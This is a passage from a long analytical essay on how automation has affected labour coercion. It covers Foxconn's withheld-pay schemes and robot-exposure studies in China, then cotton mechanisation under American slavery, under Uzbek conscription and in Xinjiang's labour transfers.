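The workers who remained saw little change over six years in which Apple and its suppliers automated several steps of assembly. Typical overtime fell and the investigators found no children working, both real improvements. But 3,000 yuan (about 420 dollars) bought slightly less in 2025 than in 2019, and supervisors still decided who received overtime. Because basic pay is hard to live on in Zhengzhou, they could punish slow work or complaints by withholding it. China Labor Watch also found that surveillance had become stricter. Foxconn staff threatened a former worker who had posted videos about harassment, and exposed the worker's name and home address.

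Foxconn used delayed pay to keep dispatch workers through the busy months. One group received a basic salary, plus a bonus of 4,800 to 9,800 yuan after 90 days in a row. Anyone who left sooner lost all of the bonus. The other group earned 25 to 28 yuan an hour. Foxconn's agencies paid 12 yuan of the hourly rate each month and held back the rest until the end of the following month. Workers who resigned before the 25th of that following month forfeited the withheld pay.

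For example, a woman earning 25 yuan an hour who works 250 hours a month is owed 6,250 yuan at the end of her first month but receives 3,000. If she resigns on the 24th of the second month, she loses the 3,250 yuan held back from the first month and about 2,600 from the second, nearly a month's full pay in total.

China Labor Watch argues that this may be forced labour, because withheld wages and the abuse of a worker's vulnerability are both on the ILO's list of warning signs. But it also found that Foxconn did not keep identity documents or charge recruitment fees, and most workers described resigning as fairly simple. The bonus alone would look like an ordinary reward for staying. The hourly scheme is harder to defend, since it takes back wages for work already done. If workers stay mainly because they cannot afford that loss, they face a real penalty for leaving even though they are free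 to resign.

In 2020, more than 1,000 dispatch workers at Foxconn's Chengdu plant protested over three months of unpaid subsidies and bonuses, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China Labor Watch report alleges multiple illegal labour practices* (2023).

Students had the worst pay, at 12 yuan an hour with no bonus, and worked nights and overtime although Chinese rules for students on work placements forbid both. The investigators found no interns in the legal sense, because the students had signed employment contracts. Some said their vocational colleges would withhold their diplomas unless they completed the placement. An 18-year-old whom the investigators call Ms Li made just over 3,000 yuan a month, and sometimes ate only steamed bread to save money for college.

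A campaign group chose whom to interview, and 102 people cannot represent a workforce that size. The finding on dispatch workers is better supported than the rest, because Apple confirmed in 2019 that their share exceeded its standards (Fortune, 2019). Much of the account of pay is based on contracts and agency advertisements that the investigators collected. The extent of the harassment is harder to judge.

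### What robots did to pay and hours across China

Studying one factory cannot establish whether robots changed conditions there, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. To study the question nationally, Giuntella and colleagues followed 7,098 non-farm wage workers through four rounds of the China Family Panel Studies, a national household survey, between 2010 and 2016.

They could not see which workers had robots in their own factory, so they estimated each city's exposure to robots. For each industry, they multiplied the number of robots per thousand workers nationally by the industry's share of the city's jobs in 2000, then added up the results. If electronics had 10 robots per thousand workers and car-making had 40, a city with 20 per cent of its jobs in electronics and 5 per cent in cars would score 4, while one with 2 per cent and 1 per cent would score 0.6. As more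 robots arrived, the first city's score would rise much faster. The economists then followed the same people over time and compared how they fared in cities where the score rose faster with how they fared where it rose more slowly.

Factories in a city might also buy robots because local wages are rising or workers are leaving, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. The study therefore used only the part of the growth in robots that tracked their spread through the same industries in nine European countries, which conditions in a Chinese city could hardly have caused.

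When a city's exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation, a worker's chance of having a job fell by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 81 per cent. Among those who kept working, hourly earnings fell by about 8 per cent and monthly hours rose by about 8 per cent, or 18 hours on an average of 220. Annual earnings hardly changed. People with less education bore most of the losses in jobs and hourly pay. Men's hourly pay fell more than women's, but women's hours rose more. Young workers were more likely to take technical training, and older ones were more likely to retire early.

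The fall in hourly pay fits the bargaining model, in which a cheaper machine lowers the wages of people who still have their jobs. The longer hours matter just as much for exploitation. The economists think workers worked more to make up for lower pay and because they feared unemployment. Employers may also have demanded the longer hours. Survey data on hours don't show whether workers asked for overtime or were afraid to refuse it, and Foxconn's low basic pay leads to both.

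Households absorbed some of the shock by borrowing. *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022), an earlier version of the research, found that families in more exposed cities spent and saved as much as before but borrowed about 10 per cent more. They had slightly fewer children, gave 10 per cent more time to their children's education and invested 24 per cent more in after-school classes. These families seem to have decided that their children should not depend on factory work.

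The employment result is the most reliable. It holds when the economists leave out electronics or car-making, and it is larger when they compare only 2010 with 2016. The results on pay and hours cover fewer people and end in 2014, because the 2016 survey did not record the income of people who had stayed in the same job. Comparing 2010 directly with 2014 roughly halves the estimated effects, to a fall of 3.4 per cent in hourly pay and a rise of 4.9 per cent in hours. The direction of these effects is probably right, but their size is uncertain.

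The best-known evidence on robots and injuries comes from outside China. In 2022 Rania Gihleb, Giuntella, Luca Stella and Wang reported that American areas with one standard deviation more exposure to robots had about 1.2 fewer work injuries a year for every 100 workers. Mental health problems and deaths linked to drugs and alcohol rose in the same areas. German workers more exposed to robots did less physically demanding work and had fewer disabilities, with no clear change in their mental health. Robots probably prevent some injuries in China too, for example in polishing, but workers there have longer hours and weaker inspection, so the American figure may not apply.

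None of this research measures abuse such as shouting, sexual harassment, withheld bonuses or threats against people who complain, so it cannot show whether supervisors became more or less abusive after robots arrived. The Chinese household survey provides data on hours, pay and employment, but it probably misses many dispatch workers, who live in a factory dormitory for three months and then move on. Undercover investigation remains the main source on abuse and on dispatch workers, but it cannot separate the effect of robots from other changes at the plant.

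### How far dark factories and humanoids have spread

Some Chinese factories now run with almost nobody on the floor. Owners call them dark factories because machines do not need the lights on. *‘So much to learn from China!’* (2026) reports that the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi says its Beijing plant runs around the clock without production workers and can make a phone every second at full speed. Xiaomi has also said the plant can make about ten million phones a year, which is closer to one every three seconds. Xinhua's *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026) reported that the electronics company TCL makes an air conditioner every seven seconds on an unstaffed line in Guangzhou.

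These plants still employ people. At a dark ore-processing plant in north-eastern China, staff run the machines from a control room two kilometres away, and a machine-tool maker in Shenyang has converted three of its workshops, according to Xinhua. Such plants are also less common than official totals suggest. China's government had recognised more than 56,000 "basic" smart factories by September 2026, but it grades factories on their use of data and automation, and a factory can qualify while employing thousands. By December only about 750 had reached the "excellence" level and 49 the top one, according to *China Now Has 1,260 5G Factories and AI Agents Running Assembly Lines* (2026).

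Machines have nevertheless moved into tasks that Dai thought needed human hands. At TCL's television factory in Huizhou, a robot with 3D vision has been plugging in signal and interface connectors since 2025. An engineer at the factory says in Guangming Online's *Inside China's factories, computing power is reshaping manufacturing* (2026) that 99.8 per cent of sets pass inspection. A television is much larger than a phone and has more room for a gripper, but plugging in the connectors is a similar task.

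Humanoid robots are further behind in electronics, as they are in sewing. China shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, but China Economic Net (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, describes their factory use as mostly trials. If all 40,000 had worked day and night at human speed, they would have replaced about 80,000 people, the lower estimate of the number of dispatch workers in Zhengzhou alone, but they are nowhere near that speed in general factory work. *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (Reuters, 2026) describes a training centre in Liuzhou where an experienced trainer needed about 50 attempts to get one usable movement from a robot. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, said that "a lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working". *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) concludes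 that the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough.

### Why the busiest months still need people

In October 2026, a plant in Zhengzhou was using robot arms, driverless carts and AI cameras that spot microscopic flaws in seconds to make the iPhone 18 Pro, according to 人民网's *AI赋能中国智造 郑州智能终端产线一线观察* (2026). Two months earlier, the same plant was hiring urgently and offered temporary workers 28 yuan an hour, up from 26 in July, or a 7,800 yuan bonus for staying three months, according to Global Times' *Foxconn launches urgent multi-city recruitment drive in China* (2026).

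Apple launches its main phones in September, so most assembly work falls between July and November. DoNews reported that in September 2025 Foxconn was hiring thousands of people a day in Zhengzhou and expected to cut production within two or three months. A machine costs nearly the same whether it runs for three months or twelve, whereas a factory stops paying temporary workers when they leave.

Suppose a machine costs 100,000 yuan a year, including repairs and new tooling for each model, and does the work of one day-shift and one night-shift worker. At 28 yuan an hour and 250 hours a month each, the two workers cost 14,000 yuan a month, or 168,000 yuan a year.

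| Months a year the workstation is busy | Cost of two temporary workers | Cost of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| 7 | 98,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| 12 | 168,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |

At these prices, Foxconn would automate year-round work and hire people for the peak, because machines that already run day and night cannot produce more when orders rise in August.

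Automation can make the remaining jobs less secure. A plant might employ 100,000 people year-round and another 100,000 for the peak. If machines replace half the year-round workers, the temporary share of the peak workforce rises from half to two thirds. Permanent staff have the social insurance and sick leave that dispatch workers in Zhengzhou lack.

The peak also gives temporary workers their best chance to bargain. In 2025 the sign-on bonus in Zhengzhou rose from nothing in June to 9,800 yuan in August, because Foxconn had a deadline and too few workers. Spread over three months, the bonus exceeded the basic wage. But under the 90-day rule, workers who left for a better offer lost the bonus, which limited how much they could gain from the brief shortage.

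Cheaper machines would weaken the case for hiring temporary workers at the seasonal peak. In the example, a machine costing less than 42,000 yuan a year would be cheaper than two temporary workers even if it stood idle for nine months. Factories might also move general-purpose robots to other products when phone orders fall, although many other gadgets also sell best before Christmas. Seasonal work will probably outlast most other assembly jobs, but it won't permanently prevent full automation.

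Apple could also reduce the peak by changing its purchasing practices. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Allegedly Faced Tough Conditions Building iPhone 17* (2025) reports that China Labor Watch partly blames "unstable orders" for the conditions in Zhengzhou. In 2026 Apple launched only its most expensive phones in the autumn and was expected to hold the standard iPhone 18 until early 2027, which should spread the work over more of the year. Foxconn's bonuses that August were lower than a year earlier, which may reflect this change, but robots, weaker demand or an easier labour market could explain the drop equally well. The 2027 hiring season will be the first real test of whether steadier orders make employment more stable.

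## Cotton: machines and forced labour in the United States, Uzbekistan and Xinjiang

Many of the people who picked cotton over the past two centuries could not quit, unlike Foxconn's dispatch workers, who can leave if they are willing to lose about a month's pay. Automation ought to help such captive workers most, since it can remove the reason for holding them. Cotton is a good test of this because growers have used machines since the 1790s, often where planters or governments forced people to work.

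### The cotton gin and slavery

Cotton fibre grows wrapped around seeds, which workers have to remove before a mill can spin the fibre. Long-staple cotton has smooth seeds that simple rollers squeeze out, but in the United States it grew well only near the coast of Georgia and South Carolina. Short-staple cotton grows across the inland South, but its fuzzy seeds cling to the fibre, and a worker needed about a day to clean one pound by hand. In 1793 Eli Whitney built a gin on a Georgia plantation whose wire teeth pulled the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds. One person turning a crank could clean about 50 pounds a day.

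The cotton gin made picking the slowest step. Around 1800 a picker gathered roughly 30 pounds of cotton a day with the seeds still in it, or about 10 pounds of fibre. Cleaning those 10 pounds took another ten days by hand but a fifth of a day with the gin. The gin therefore cut the total time for picking and cleaning from 11 days to 1.2, most of it picking. A planter who wanted to sell more cotton needed more pickers in the autumn.

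| Year | Cotton crop (500-pound bales) | Enslaved people in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3,000 | 698,000 |
| 1800 | 73,000 | 894,000 |
| 1820 | 335,000 | 1,538,000 |
| 1840 | 1,348,000 | 2,487,000 |
| 1860 | 3,841,000 | 3,954,000 |

Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808, so almost all later growth in the enslaved population came from births. Traders and migrating owners moved about a million enslaved people from Virginia, Maryland and neighbouring states to the new cotton states, breaking up many families. By 1850 about 1.8 million of the 3.2 million enslaved people worked on cotton. Planters weighed the cotton each person had picked in the evening and whipped those who had fallen short.

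In the bargaining model, a machine that makes a worker's labour more valuable also raises her wage. An enslaved picker could not leave or bargain, so her owner took the whole gain, which raised her sale price. The price of a young field hand in New Orleans roughly tripled between the early 1800s and 1860.

Historians disagree about how much of this the gin explains. The enslaved population was already growing by about 2.1 per cent a year between 1770 and 1790, which contradicts an older account, repeated in many schoolbooks, that slavery was dying out in the 1790s and the gin revived it. Growth rose to about 2.5 per cent a year over the next seven decades. At the earlier rate there would have been about 3 million enslaved people in 1860 instead of nearly 4 million. The comparison is rough, because the Revolutionary War held down the earlier rate and imports raised the later one until 1808.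 The gin probably had more effect on where enslaved people lived and what their owners could earn from them than on how many there were. Owners in Virginia, whose tobacco land was wearing out, could now sell enslaved people to buyers in Mississippi and Alabama.

Angela Lakwete, a historian of technology, has shown that Southern planters already used roller gins and that several mechanics were working on better ones. Someone would probably have succeeded within a few years, because British spinning mills were paying high prices and the revolution in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had cut off one of their main suppliers. Planters also needed land, which the American government took from the Creek, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Cherokee nations.

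Scholars also disagree about why cotton picking, which was still done without machines, became faster. The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that the amount a person picked per day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. They attribute the increase mainly to new varieties of cotton with bigger bolls that were easier to pluck, while the historian Edward Baptist attributes it to planters' systematic use of torture. Olmstead and Rhode have the better evidence on the growth, since picking rates rose as the new seeds spread, but whipping explains why pickers worked at the limit of what the plants allowed.

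### Sharecropping and the mechanical picker

The Union's victory in the Civil War and the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in 1865, when people still picked all cotton by hand. Landowners needed as many pickers as before, and they soon found other ways to keep them from leaving.

Under sharecropping, a family worked a plot in return for half the crop and bought food, clothes and seed from the landowner on credit. In a hypothetical example, the family grows cotton worth 400 dollars and keeps 200. The landowner deducts 180 dollars for supplies and 40 for interest, so the family ends the year owing him 20. Several states made it a crime to leave a job while in debt to the employer. The Supreme Court struck down Alabama's law in 1911, but some planters and sheriffs kept enforcing the rule for decades. A sharecropper who faced arrest for leaving was in forced labour, even if he had agreed to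 the work.

Inventors found picking much harder to mechanise than cleaning, because bolls on one plant ripen at different times and a machine has to take the fibre without the leaves. In the 1930s John Rust and his brother Mack built a picker with rows of rotating spindles, kept moist so that the cotton would stick to them. International Harvester developed its own version, and in October 1944 eight of its machines picked a field on the Hopson plantation in Mississippi. Each picked about 1,000 pounds an hour, compared with 20 for a good hand picker. According to Hopson's accounts, picking a bale cost 5.26 dollars by machine and 39.41 by hand.

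The picker spread slowly after that. Machines harvested about 8 per cent of American cotton in 1950, half in 1960 and nearly all by 1970. Sharecropping had collapsed before machines picked much of the crop. The South had about 776,000 sharecroppers in 1930 and 347,000 in 1950. From 1933 the federal government paid landowners to plant less cotton, and many kept the money and evicted their tenants. Tractors replaced families who had ploughed with mules, and war factories hired people away in the 1940s.

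### Whether machines pushed workers out or departures drew machines in

A county could end up with more machines and fewer workers either because landowners bought machines and dismissed their workers, or because workers left and landowners had to buy machines. Yang notes in the supplement to a paper on farm mechanisation that the number of tractors per worker can also be misleading, because it rises when workers leave even if nobody buys a tractor.

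The 1927 Mississippi flood let economists study a case in which workers left for a reason unrelated to machines. That spring the river broke its levees, covered about 27,000 square miles and drove more than 600,000 people from their homes, many of them black sharecroppers. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2014) compared flooded counties with similar nearby counties that stayed dry. Black residents left the flooded counties at once and did not come back. Over the following years, landowners there modernised their farms and used more capital than landowners in the dry counties.

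Hornbeck and Naidu also found that landowners resisted the departures. At Greenville, Mississippi, planters feared that evacuated workers would never return, and the National Guard confined black families to camps on the levee, which they needed passes to leave. Swinford, writing in a university history journal, describes forced labour in the relief effort but also finds that black residents used the emergency to win some concessions. Planters would have had little reason to hold on to the workers if machines had already been the better choice.

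The flood also wrecked mules, tools and cabins, so some landowners may have modernised simply because they had to replace everything. But the change came gradually, which fits a lasting shortage of labour better than a single round of repairs. The study covers tractors and larger farms, not the mechanical picker, because no working picker was on sale in 1927. The economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev estimated in 1986 that higher wages in other jobs accounted for about four fifths of the fall in hand picking, and cheaper machines for about a fifth. So most hand pickers seem to have left for something better, while a minority, still a very large number of people, lost their work and had nothing to replace it.

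More than four million black Southerners moved to the North and West between 1940 and 1970, and how they fared depended a good deal on when they left. Those who reached Chicago or Detroit in the 1940s got jobs in steelworks, car plants and meatpacking that paid far more than cotton, although the economist Leah Boustan found that their arrival held down the wages of black workers already there. Later migrants reached the same cities when factories were closing or moving to the suburbs.

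Those who stayed in the Mississippi Delta fared worst. After machines took over the picking, planters still hired people to weed, often for about 3 dollars a day. When Congress extended the minimum wage to farm workers in 1967, at a dollar an hour, many planters switched to chemical weedkillers. Senators Robert Kennedy and Joseph Clark toured the Delta that April and found children going hungry in families that mechanisation had freed from their landlords but left without an income.

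Landowners' politics changed as well. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that Southern landowners had long used their influence in Congress to block federal welfare for farm workers, because a family with another source of income could refuse to pick cotton. Once landowners no longer needed pickers, they argue, this resistance ended and Congress passed the anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s. The timing fits, but the civil rights movement was pushing for the same laws in the same years. If Alston and Ferrie are right, mechanisation helped the displaced workers indirectly, by removing a powerful group's reason to keep them poor. That help also depended on a national government that taxed the whole country and in which the displaced were gaining votes.

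### How Uzbekistan ended forced picking by hand

Soviet planners sent thousands of picking machines to Uzbekistan, but after independence in 1991 the machines wore out and the government went back to hand picking. The rural population was growing fast, and people cost the government less than new harvesters, as The China Project's *Forced labor on China’s cotton farms will enslave Uyghurs* notes.

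The Uzbek state owned the land, set each farm a cotton quota and bought the crop at a price it set. District governors, called hokims, had to meet the quotas, so they ordered schools, hospitals and offices to supply pickers. Pannier (2026) reports in *Is Cotton Back in Fashion in Uzbekistan?* that the government conscripted between one and two million people a year, including schoolchildren, students and teachers. Anyone who refused risked losing a job or a university place.

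The Cotton Campaign, a coalition of unions, investors and human rights groups, asked clothing companies to stop buying Uzbek cotton. Accounts date the boycott to 2006 (BEARR Trust's *The cotton curse*), 2009 (Pannier) or 2011 (Global Voices' *Boycotting Xinjiang cotton* (2024)), probably because companies joined over several years. Eventually 331 brands took part. The government kept conscripting pickers, but it gradually stopped sending young children.

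Policy changed after Shavkat Mirziyoyev became president in late 2016. He had been in charge of the harvest as prime minister, and he said in 2017 that the government had never paid people a salary for it. His government raised pay for picking, recalled students and teachers from the fields and made it a crime to force people to pick. ILO monitors estimated that about 170,000 people picked under coercion in 2018 and 102,000 in 2019. Uzbek Forum for Human Rights' *Unfinished work in the fight against forced labor* (2020) lists soldiers, bank staff, health workers and market traders among those still under pressure to pick in 2019. For the 2021 harvest, the ILO found that 99 per cent of pickers had worked voluntarily. The Uzbek Forum, a Berlin-based group whose monitors had documented the abuses for years, also found no systematic forced labour that season, and the Cotton Campaign ended the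 boycott in March 2022.

Large-scale forced labour ended in Uzbekistan before machines replaced the pickers, as slavery had in the United States. Pickers still gathered most of Uzbekistan's 2021 crop by hand. Global Voices credits international pressure. That pressure was probably necessary, since the government wanted to sell yarn and clothing to Western brands and borrow from development banks. But it was not enough, because the boycott had failed to end the system for about a decade before a new president decided that cooperating was worth more than forced labour.

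Neighbouring Turkmenistan shows how much depended on that decision. It also grows cotton and has the same Soviet inheritance, Western brands boycott its cotton too, and the United States has banned imports of it since 2018. Yet in November, *Turkmenistan Cotton Harvest* (Olzhbaekova, 2026) reported that teachers, health workers and employees of state companies were still paying part of their salaries to avoid picking.

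### What harvesting machines changed for Uzbek pickers and farmers

Small-scale coercion has continued in Uzbekistan when voluntary pickers ran short, as in the 2024 harvest, according to The Diplomat's *Pickers and Clusters* (2025). The Uzbek Forum's *Will Uzbekistan Finally Solve the Problem of Forced Labor Through Mechanization?* (2026) reports that hokims (local governors) must still ensure that farmers deliver about 4 per cent of their quota each day. Farmers cannot offer enough to attract pickers because the official cotton price has barely moved in three years while living costs have risen, so some hokims pressure state employees to pick. On 5 October 2025, 32 staff of a library centre in the Bukhara region picked 1,503 kilograms of cotton. They signed a statement that they had volunteered, but the labour inspectorate penalised the centre's head for coercion. Bank staff reportedly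 had to pick at weekends or pay someone to replace them.

The government has responded by mechanising the harvest, and it moved quickly in 2026. Euronews' *Uzbekistan sets higher 2027 cotton yield target after record harvest* (2026) reported a crop of more than five million tonnes, about a quarter more than in 2025, with machines picking around 85 per cent of it. The state news agency, in UZA's *Tarixiy marra* (2026), credits over 3,000 machines working for 30 to 35 days, and says that two provinces, Jizzakh and Syrdarya, used no hand pickers at all. Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe, gives a lower share of 75 to 80 per cent. On 890,000 hectares, the official share means that each machine cleared seven or eight hectares a day, which modern harvesters can do. Some caution about the totals is still reasonable, because officials under quotas have a motive to inflate them,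 and in the early 1980s Uzbek officials reported millions of tonnes of nonexistent cotton to Moscow.

The hand harvest is still large. If people picked 15 per cent of five million tonnes, they gathered 750,000 tonnes. At the librarians' rate of 47 kilograms a day, that is 16 million days of work, or about 450,000 people working every day for five weeks. Experienced pickers are faster, so the true number is probably lower. With the Radio Azattyq figures, the number would be between 600,000 and 760,000. The government plans to end hand picking from 2027 and to stop growing cotton on nearly 53,000 hectares that large machines cannot reach.

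If it succeeds, hokims will have no reason to send librarians to the fields. But most Uzbek pickers are now volunteers. ILO monitors found that most were rural women, many of whom had few other chances in the year to earn cash. Machines that would have spared such women forced work in 2010 will take away their paid jobs in 2027.

Machines have done little for Uzbek cotton farmers. Human Rights Watch's *Farmers Have No Freedom* (2026), written with the Uzbek Forum and based on interviews with 75 farmers, describes officials who insulted and slapped farmers for missing quotas, threatened to seize their land and in a few cases had the police detain them. Private processing companies, known as clusters, have often paid farmers late or not at all. One farmer said, "It is as if we have become hired workers for someone, not landowners." The government rejected most of the findings and pointed to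 new laws that protect farmers. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights* mentions a leaked recording from July 2025 in which a senior presidential adviser threatened local officials with violence over missed quotas, which suggests that the pressure comes from senior levels of government.

The government also decides how farmers mechanise. It ordered them to plant all their cotton in rows spaced to suit the harvesters, on land where they may not grow anything else. The state still forces farmers to produce silk, for which rural families raise the silkworms by hand, according to Uzbek Forum for Human Rights' *State-Imposed Forced Labor and Exploitation in Uzbekistan’s Silk Sector* (2026).

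### How much of Xinjiang's cotton machines pick

Xinjiang, in China's far west, is the homeland of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. The region grew 5.69 million tonnes of cotton in 2024, or 92.3 per cent of China's crop, according to Xinhua's *Xinjiang remains China's top cotton producer for 32 consecutive years* (2025). That was more than a fifth of the world's crop.

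Chinese officials often answer accusations of forced picking by citing figures on mechanisation, which do not all measure the same thing. The most detailed criticism of these figures is in *Forced Labor in Xinjiang and Central Asia* (Zenz, 2025). Adrian Zenz, a German researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, works mainly from Chinese government documents.

| Year | Share by machine | Source | What the figure covers |
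|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 35% | Chinese Academy of Engineering | Harvest |
| 2020 | 70% | Foreign Ministry | Harvest, on two thirds of the cotton area |
| 2020 | 35% | Xinjiang government | Harvest, southern Xinjiang only |
| 2021 | Over 85% | Foreign Ministry | Harvest, with no data published |
| 2024 | Over 85% | Chinese Academy of Engineering | Harvest |
| 2025 | 97–97.5% | Government white paper and state television | Ploughing, planting and harvesting combined |

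Most Uyghurs live in southern Xinjiang, where fields are small and scattered. German journalists used satellite images to see how quickly fields were cleared, since a machine can pick in hours a field that takes people weeks. Zenz reports their estimate that people had picked about 96 per cent of the fields in the southern region of Kashgar by hand.

The 97.5 per cent mechanisation rate that CGTN (2025) gives for the latest harvest probably covers ploughing and planting as well as picking. Chinese statisticians usually weight ploughing at 40 per cent and planting and harvesting at 30 per cent each. If machines did all the ploughing and planting, a rate of 97.5 per cent means that they picked about 92 per cent of the crop, which is plausible given the figure of over 85 per cent that the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) published for 2024. But the government had already claimed over 85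 per cent for 2021, so either mechanisation stalled for three years or the earlier claim was premature.

Even 10 per cent of the 2024 crop is about 1.4 million tonnes of cotton, including the seeds. If a practised picker gathers 80 kilograms a day, picking that much by hand takes roughly 300,000 people two months. State media reported in 2022 that machines still could not harvest the premium long-staple cotton of the south, according to the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *How Beijing Forces Uyghurs to Pick Cotton*.

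### How the state sends Uyghurs to work

From 2017 China held one to two million Uyghurs and members of other minorities in camps it called vocational training centres. It moved some detainees straight from the camps into factories, a practice Zenz thinks ended in late 2019. Cotton picking is part of a larger programme, called labour transfer, which applies to people outside the camps.

Officials go from door to door, record who in each household has a job and press those without one to accept a placement. Zenz cites a 2019 internal order from Yarkand county that "lazy persons" and "drunkards" should receive repeated "thought education". The county's lists of such people included some as old as 77, and officials sent two people on one list to pick cotton in another county. Three mainly Uyghur regions mobilised at least 570,000 people for the 2018 harvest, according to The World's *Xinjiang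 cotton fields shown to be using forced labor* (2024). Newlines Institute (2020) reported that supervisors travelled with the pickers, checked that their state of mind was "stable" and held political classes. Some areas put children and old people into state care while the pickers were away.

The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *Unprecedented Whistleblower Testimony from Inside China's Police Apparatus* (2026) presents the account of Zhang Yabo, a police officer in Xinjiang until 2023 who supervised transfers to the cotton fields between 2018 and 2020. He described armed convoys, confiscated identity cards, ten-hour days and a ban on prayer. He said that from early 2023 the authorities detained people for up to 15 days if they had refused transfers. He later testified to the German parliament, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader*.

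China denies any forced labour in Xinjiang and describes the transfers as voluntary help for poor farmers. The programme does raise some people's incomes, as Zenz accepts. His foundation campaigns against communism and China has placed sanctions on him, so his interpretations should be read with some care. But most of his evidence comes from official Chinese documents, and the UN human rights office adopted his distinction between camp labour and labour transfers in its 2022 assessment. Zhang's testimony is one man's account, though it agrees with the documents.

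The hardest question is how many of the people transferred would have gone anyway. Zenz estimates that up to two million are at risk of coercion, which is not a count of forced workers. Nobody can interview the workers freely, and a person who knows that refusal may lead to detention will tell an auditor that she volunteered. Zenz calls such agreement "structurally forced consent", according to Radio Free Asia's *Newly published documents reveal how China skirts forced labor scrutiny in Xinjiang*.

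### How machines supplied workers for the factories

In southern Xinjiang, mechanised harvesting has helped officials move Uyghurs from farms into other supervised work. Harvesting machines need large, continuous fields, so officials press smallholders to lease their plots to state cooperatives or companies. The families receive rent, and officials classify their members as surplus labour and transfer them to factories, many of which spin yarn or sew clothes. According to Zenz, 58,000 households in Aqsu prefecture handed over 154,500 hectares, an average of 2.7 hectares each, and officials transferred 73,300 people. Awat county planned to mechanise all its picking in this way and to "liberate the peasants" from their land.

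Some of these families may have wanted a factory wage and a steady rent. But where officials could detain people for refusing, the harvester ended one kind of forced work and made people available for another. The advocates' argument does not account for this. The mechanical picker also left families in the American South without land or work, but they were free to go to Chicago. In Xinjiang, the authorities decide where displaced farmers go, and since 2021 an official monitoring system has made it hard for workers to leave their assigned jobs.

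### The American import ban

In January 2021 the United States banned imports of cotton from Xinjiang. Congress went further with the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022. Customs officers normally need evidence about a particular shipment before they can stop it, but the Act makes them presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labour unless the importer provides clear and convincing evidence that it does not. A company importing shirts from Vietnam may therefore have to trace the cotton through the sewing factory, the weaver and the spinner back to the farm.

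The presumption inevitably blocks some goods made without forced labour. Zenz accepts this because the alternative is relying on inspections, which cannot work where workers are afraid to speak. The Act has kept some Xinjiang cotton out of American shops, but there is little sign that it has changed policy in Xinjiang. The region's cotton crop has grown, and its labour transfers reached a record 3.4 million in 2025, according to the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation. That figure counts placements, so one person may appear several times.

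The boycott of Uzbek cotton had more leverage than the American ban on Xinjiang cotton. Uzbekistan needed foreign customers for its textiles, while Xinjiang's cotton goes mostly to Chinese mills, which sell much of their cloth at home. Many countries also have no comparable ban, as witnesses told American trade officials in April, so a brand can send suspect cotton to those markets and clean cotton to the United States. New Chinese rules allow the government to punish foreign companies that drop Chinese suppliers under political pressure, the Uyghur Human Rights Project reported the same month. Brands now risk penalties in China if they refuse Xinjiang cotton and having their goods stopped at American ports if they use it.

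### Why coercion can outlast the need for pickers

A captor who wants only labour will go on forcing someone to work for as long as

value of the work + value of controlling the worker > cost of guarding and keeping her

and for him the second term is zero. In an invented example, a forced picker gathers cotton worth 300 dollars a month, and her transport, guards, food and pay cost 200. The captor gains 100. If a machine can do her work for 120, her labour is worth no more than 120 to him. He would lose 80 a month by keeping her, so he lets her go. Now suppose that the captor is a government that would pay 150 a month to have her away from her village and under supervision. The left side is then 270, still more than 200, and she stays at work after the machine arrives.

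Zenz's study comparing Xinjiang with Uzbekistan concludes that the Chinese government places such a value on control. It argues that Uzbek coercion was mainly economic, whereas Xinjiang's programme "is predominantly designed to achieve Beijing’s wider ethnopolitical goals" (synopsis quoted by Just Style). Chinese researchers have written that labour transfers would reduce the density of the Uyghur population and "crack open the solidified society in southern Xinjiang".

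There is an economic motive too. China has moved spinning and clothing factories to Xinjiang and needs people to staff them, so either motive could explain the record number of transfers. Other features of the programme are hard to explain by output alone. Political classes and bans on prayer don't produce more cotton, a planter would have no use for a 77-year-old picker, and detaining people for 15 days costs money and loses their work. These features make sense if officials value obedience for its own sake.

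Machines could still eventually weaken this kind of coercion. In the example, if a machine did the picking for nothing, the left side would fall to 150 and forced work would no longer be worth its cost. But the government would still want control, and it could look for cheaper methods such as detention, electronic surveillance or boarding schools for the children, all of which China already uses in Xinjiang. A family that has leased its fields to a cooperative would also have no farm to go back to if the transfers stopped.

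## What happens to workers when factory jobs go

The black families who left Mississippi for Chicago in the 1940s had better-paid work waiting for them, but most of those who lost their work to machines twenty years later did not. Whether today's factory workers would be better off without their jobs also depends on what they could do next. There is evidence on this from Bangladesh, where factories dismissed tens of thousands of child workers in 1993; Ethiopia, where economists used a lottery to decide who was offered a factory job; and Mexico, where exporting areas competed with robots in the United States. Only the Mexican case involves machines, but the other two also show how people manage without a factory wage.

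### The children whom Bangladeshi factories dismissed

In 1992 the American senator Tom Harkin introduced the Child Labor Deterrence Act, a bill to ban imports of goods that children under 15 had helped to make. Congress never passed it, but Bangladeshi factories were selling about 60 per cent of their clothes to the United States. According to UNICEF's *State of the World's Children* (1997), owners began hiding children from American buyers or sending them home. When Harkin reintroduced the bill in 1993, owners dismissed an estimated 50,000 children, most of them girls. This was about three quarters of the children in the industry.

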